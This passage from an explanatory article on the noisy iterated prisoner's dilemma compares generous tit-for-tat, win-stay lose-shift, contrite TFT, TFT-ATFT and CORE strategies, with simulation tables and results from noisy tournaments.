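q < 1 − c/(ub).

Above this limit, AllD does better against generous TFT than generous TFT does against itself. When errors are negligible, the limit is 1 − c/b. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) give the same value in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. At the limit, every opponent earns the same against generous TFT, which makes it what Boerlijst and colleagues call an equalizer.

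Within the limit, a generous TFT can resist AllD and also earn more against a copy of itself than WSLS earns against its own copy. When errors are rare, this requires a q between 1/3 and 1 − c/b, which is possible if b/c is above 1.5. WSLS resists AllD only if b/c is above 2.

With Axelrod's payoffs, AllD earns about 1 + 4q against generous TFT, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is below 1/2. But a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and 3q in the next, which averages more than 3 if q is above 1/3. Generous TFT with q between 1/5 and 1/3 therefore resists both and still earns more than WSLS. At q = 1/3, AllD earns about 2.33 against generous TFT, compared with about 3 against WSLS.

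Players with longer memories can forgive a single defection more often, but a slip still leads to just as many defections on average. Glynatsi and colleagues studied strategies that count the other player's defections over the last n rounds. To sustain cooperation, such a strategy must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each defection it remembers. With the smallest reduction that works, one slip leads to b/(b − c) defections on average whatever n is, because a longer memory makes each response weaker but repeats it for more rounds.

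### Why WSLS still spreads

Like TFT, generous TFT is vulnerable to AllC. When q is below the limit, an AllC player among generous TFT players scores slightly more than they do. At b = 3, c = 1, q = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, the advantage is about 0.018 a round, compared with 0.95 among ordinary TFT players. AllC therefore replaces generous TFT much more slowly than it replaces TFT, but AllD can invade after it does. WSLS avoids this problem because it exploits AllC.

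Imhof and colleagues added generous TFT to the four strategies already in their population of 10,000 players. The table shows the long-run shares with c = 1.

| b | q | Limit on q (1 − c/b) | AllD | WSLS | Generous TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/10 | 0.33 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 0.50 | 30.3% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
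| 2 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 5.0% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 89.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 1/10 | 0.60 | 3.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 2.0% | 92.9% | 5.1% |
| 2.5 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 2.1% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

At b = 3, WSLS's share was 100% for every q.

At low benefits, generous TFT spreads only if q is clearly below the limit. At b = 1.5, it makes up most of the population when q = 1/10, although it corrects mistakes less well than it would with a higher q. Without generous TFT, AllD's share at this benefit was 97.4%.

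At b = 2.5 and above, WSLS dominates even when generous TFT has q = 1/2 and earns more against a copy of itself than WSLS does. WSLS's resistance to AllC can explain its success in these runs, but more efficient error correction therefore can't.

WSLS and generous TFT also cooperate poorly with each other. At q = 1/3, a single slip between them disrupts about ten rounds on average. When errors are rare and b/c is above 1.5, each strategy earns more against a copy of itself than the other earns against it, so neither can easily invade the other.

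### Contrite TFT

Sugden proposed contrite TFT, in which a player accepts punishment for its own mistakes instead of forgiving at random. The player tracks whether each side is in good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player who defects keeps its good standing only if the other player was in bad standing at the time.

Contrite TFT defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. If player 2 slips, the players recover as follows.

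| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standing after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D* | Player 2 bad |
| 2 | D | C | Both good |
| 3 | C | C | Both good |

Player 2 cooperates in round 2 because it is in bad standing. Player 1 can defect in that round without losing its good standing, so player 2 has no reason to retaliate. With Axelrod's payoffs, the pair loses 2 points from the slip, compared with 5 for a WSLS pair. Two generous TFT players with q = 1/2 lose the same 2 points on average, but contrite TFT does so without forgiving deliberate defectors.

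A player who deliberately defects once against contrite TFT earns T and then S, which is less than the 2R from two rounds of cooperation. AllC doesn't do better than contrite TFT either, because it misses the chance to earn T from a partner who is making amends. Boerlijst and colleagues credit Sugden with proving that contrite TFT is evolutionarily stable when slips are possible but rare, and add that it invades defectors as well as TFT does.

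Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolution among strategies that could respond to standing, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a 0.1% error rate. They ran 100 simulations starting from AllD at each of two values of T. At T = 3.5, 71 ended with contrite TFT or a similar strategy, 20 with WSLS or one similar to it, and nine with a less cooperative strategy. At T = 5.5, where AllD can invade WSLS, 79 ended with contrite TFT or a close relative, and the other 21 with versions of Remorse, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is in bad standing.

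These simulations included slips but not misreading, which can trap two contrite players. In the next table, player 1 misreads player 2's cooperation in round 1 as a defection.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | In bad standing, according to player 1 | In bad standing, according to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Player 2 | Nobody |
| 2 | D | C | Nobody | Player 1 |
| 3 | C | D | Player 2 | Nobody |
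| 4 | D | C | Nobody | Player 1 |

Each player believes its own defections are justified and the other's are not. They alternate like two TFT players, averaging (T + S)/2 each, until another error. Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that contrition works only if players know when they have made a mistake. Generous TFT and WSLS don't require this knowledge, but Boyd and Mathew note that previous work had shown these strategies coping with misreading only when errors are rare.

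Contrite TFT is also more demanding than its short description suggests. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2020) shows that it needs only four internal states, but no fixed number of past moves is enough to define it. During a long alternation of defections, for example, a player must know how the alternation began to tell whose defections are justified.

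### TFT-ATFT

Yi and colleagues looked for a strategy that corrects slips but needs to remember only the last two rounds. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory, four passed all three of their tests for a successful strategy. No deterministic strategy with a one-round memory passes all three. The four differ only in how they respond when both players slip at once, and only one of them recovers from that too.

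This strategy is TFT-ATFT, where ATFT stands for anti-TFT. It normally plays TFT, but after its own mistake it plays the opposite of the other player's last move. It goes back to TFT once both players cooperate, or if the other player defects twice in a row while TFT-ATFT cooperates. If two TFT-ATFT players meet and player 2 defects by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation in three steps.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Why player 2 makes this move |
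|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D* | Mistake |
| 2 | D | D | Opposite of player 1's cooperation |
| 3 | D | C | Opposite of player 1's defection |
| 4 | C | C | Opposite of player 1's defection |

Murase and Baek interpret player 2's cooperation in round 3 as accepting punishment. Player 1 plays ordinary TFT throughout. Player 2's second defection, in round 2, looks like a strange way to make amends, but without it the players would take turns defecting, as two TFT players do after a mistake.

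After a mistake, two TFT-ATFT players return to cooperation after four defections, compared with three for WSLS, and with Axelrod's payoffs the pair loses 6 points instead of 5. But TFT-ATFT resists AllD, because only its own mistake can start its anti-TFT phase, and two defections in a row by the opponent end that phase. It also exploits AllC by continuing to defect after its own mistake.

Yi and colleagues tested TFT-ATFT against all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies in a large population with b/c = 2 and a 1% error rate. TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. WSLS is vulnerable to AllD under these conditions because it needs a b/c of at least 2.04 to resist it. The test did not include generous TFT, contrite TFT or any other strategy with a two-round memory.

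Misreading is a problem here too. A TFT-ATFT player that misreads a cooperation as a defection retaliates without knowing that it has made a mistake, and the two players then take turns defecting until one of them slips. Yi and colleagues conclude that cooperation survives if misreading is much rarer than slips. Cooperation between WSLS players doesn't depend on this condition.

### Coordinated reciprocity

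WSLS can become harder to exploit if it punishes defections for longer. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a family of strategies called CORE that do this by keeping a single running count. The count rises by 1, up to a maximum of m, when both players make the same move. When their moves differ, it drops to 0 if it was at m, and otherwise falls by 1, but not below 0. The player cooperates only when the count is m.

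WSLS makes the same moves as CORE with m = 1. After a slip, two CORE players both defect for m rounds before cooperating again. When errors are rare, each player therefore defects in about (1 + 2m)ε of rounds. Zhang and colleagues show that CORE is an equilibrium if m ≥ c/(b − c), or equivalently b/c ≥ 1 + 1/m. The table uses this condition and their formula for the cooperation rate.

| m | Rounds of mutual defection after a slip | Lowest b/c for an equilibrium | Cooperation at ε = 0.01 |
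|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | 1 | 2 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 95.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 89.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 1.125 | 85.2% |

Longer punishment allows cooperation at lower benefits, but it makes accidents more harmful. Zhang and colleagues had 50 versions of CORE compete, with m from 1 to 50, and a moderate value of m became the most common. At b/c = 1.2, adding CORE with m of 8 or more to the sixteen memory-one strategies greatly increased cooperation.

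Strategies in a related family, all-or-none, cooperate only if the players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. Two all-or-none players rarely cooperate if their values of k differ, while CORE players with different values of m still cooperate much of the time. CORE also recovers slightly better from a second mistake during the punishment, because that mistake usually lowers its count by only 1.

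At any given b/c, generous TFT can recover from a slip with fewer defections than CORE. At b/c = 1.2, CORE needs m = 5 to be an equilibrium, so a slip leads to 11 defections on average when errors are rare. Generous TFT can have a q as high as 1/6, at which a slip leads to 6 defections on average. But CORE exploits AllC, so unconditional cooperators can't gradually replace it as they can replace generous TFT.

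### Tournaments with noise

In a tournament, a strategy has to do well against many different opponents, not just copies of itself. Generous strategies had done better than TFT in earlier noisy tournaments. Contrite TFT did even better when the other players had also adapted to noise, while WSLS was not robust.

Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to their reproduction of Axelrod's second tournament. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and TFT lost first place. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, and TFT in 70%. Borufsen's program, which has rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections, had been TFT's closest rival without errors. With errors, it came tenth but still beat TFT. Knight and colleagues don't discuss where WSLS ranked in the noisy tournaments.

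Generous TFT did well even without errors. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's original field, generous TFT with q = 0.33 came third and TFT fourth. Another generous strategy, which is less likely to forgive a defection if it has just cooperated itself than if it has just defected, came first, and Borufsen's program came second.

In a much larger field of 272 strategies, strategies that researchers had trained by computer took many of the top places. The best of the original entries to Axelrod's tournament came 16th without errors, but 5th with a 1% error rate and 3rd with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entries were too complex for the cooperative field of 1980 but benefited from their extra rules when moves could go wrong. They also caution that rerunning Axelrod's tournament with errors is not entirely fair to the original entrants,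 because many would probably have added ways to correct errors if the rules had included errors.
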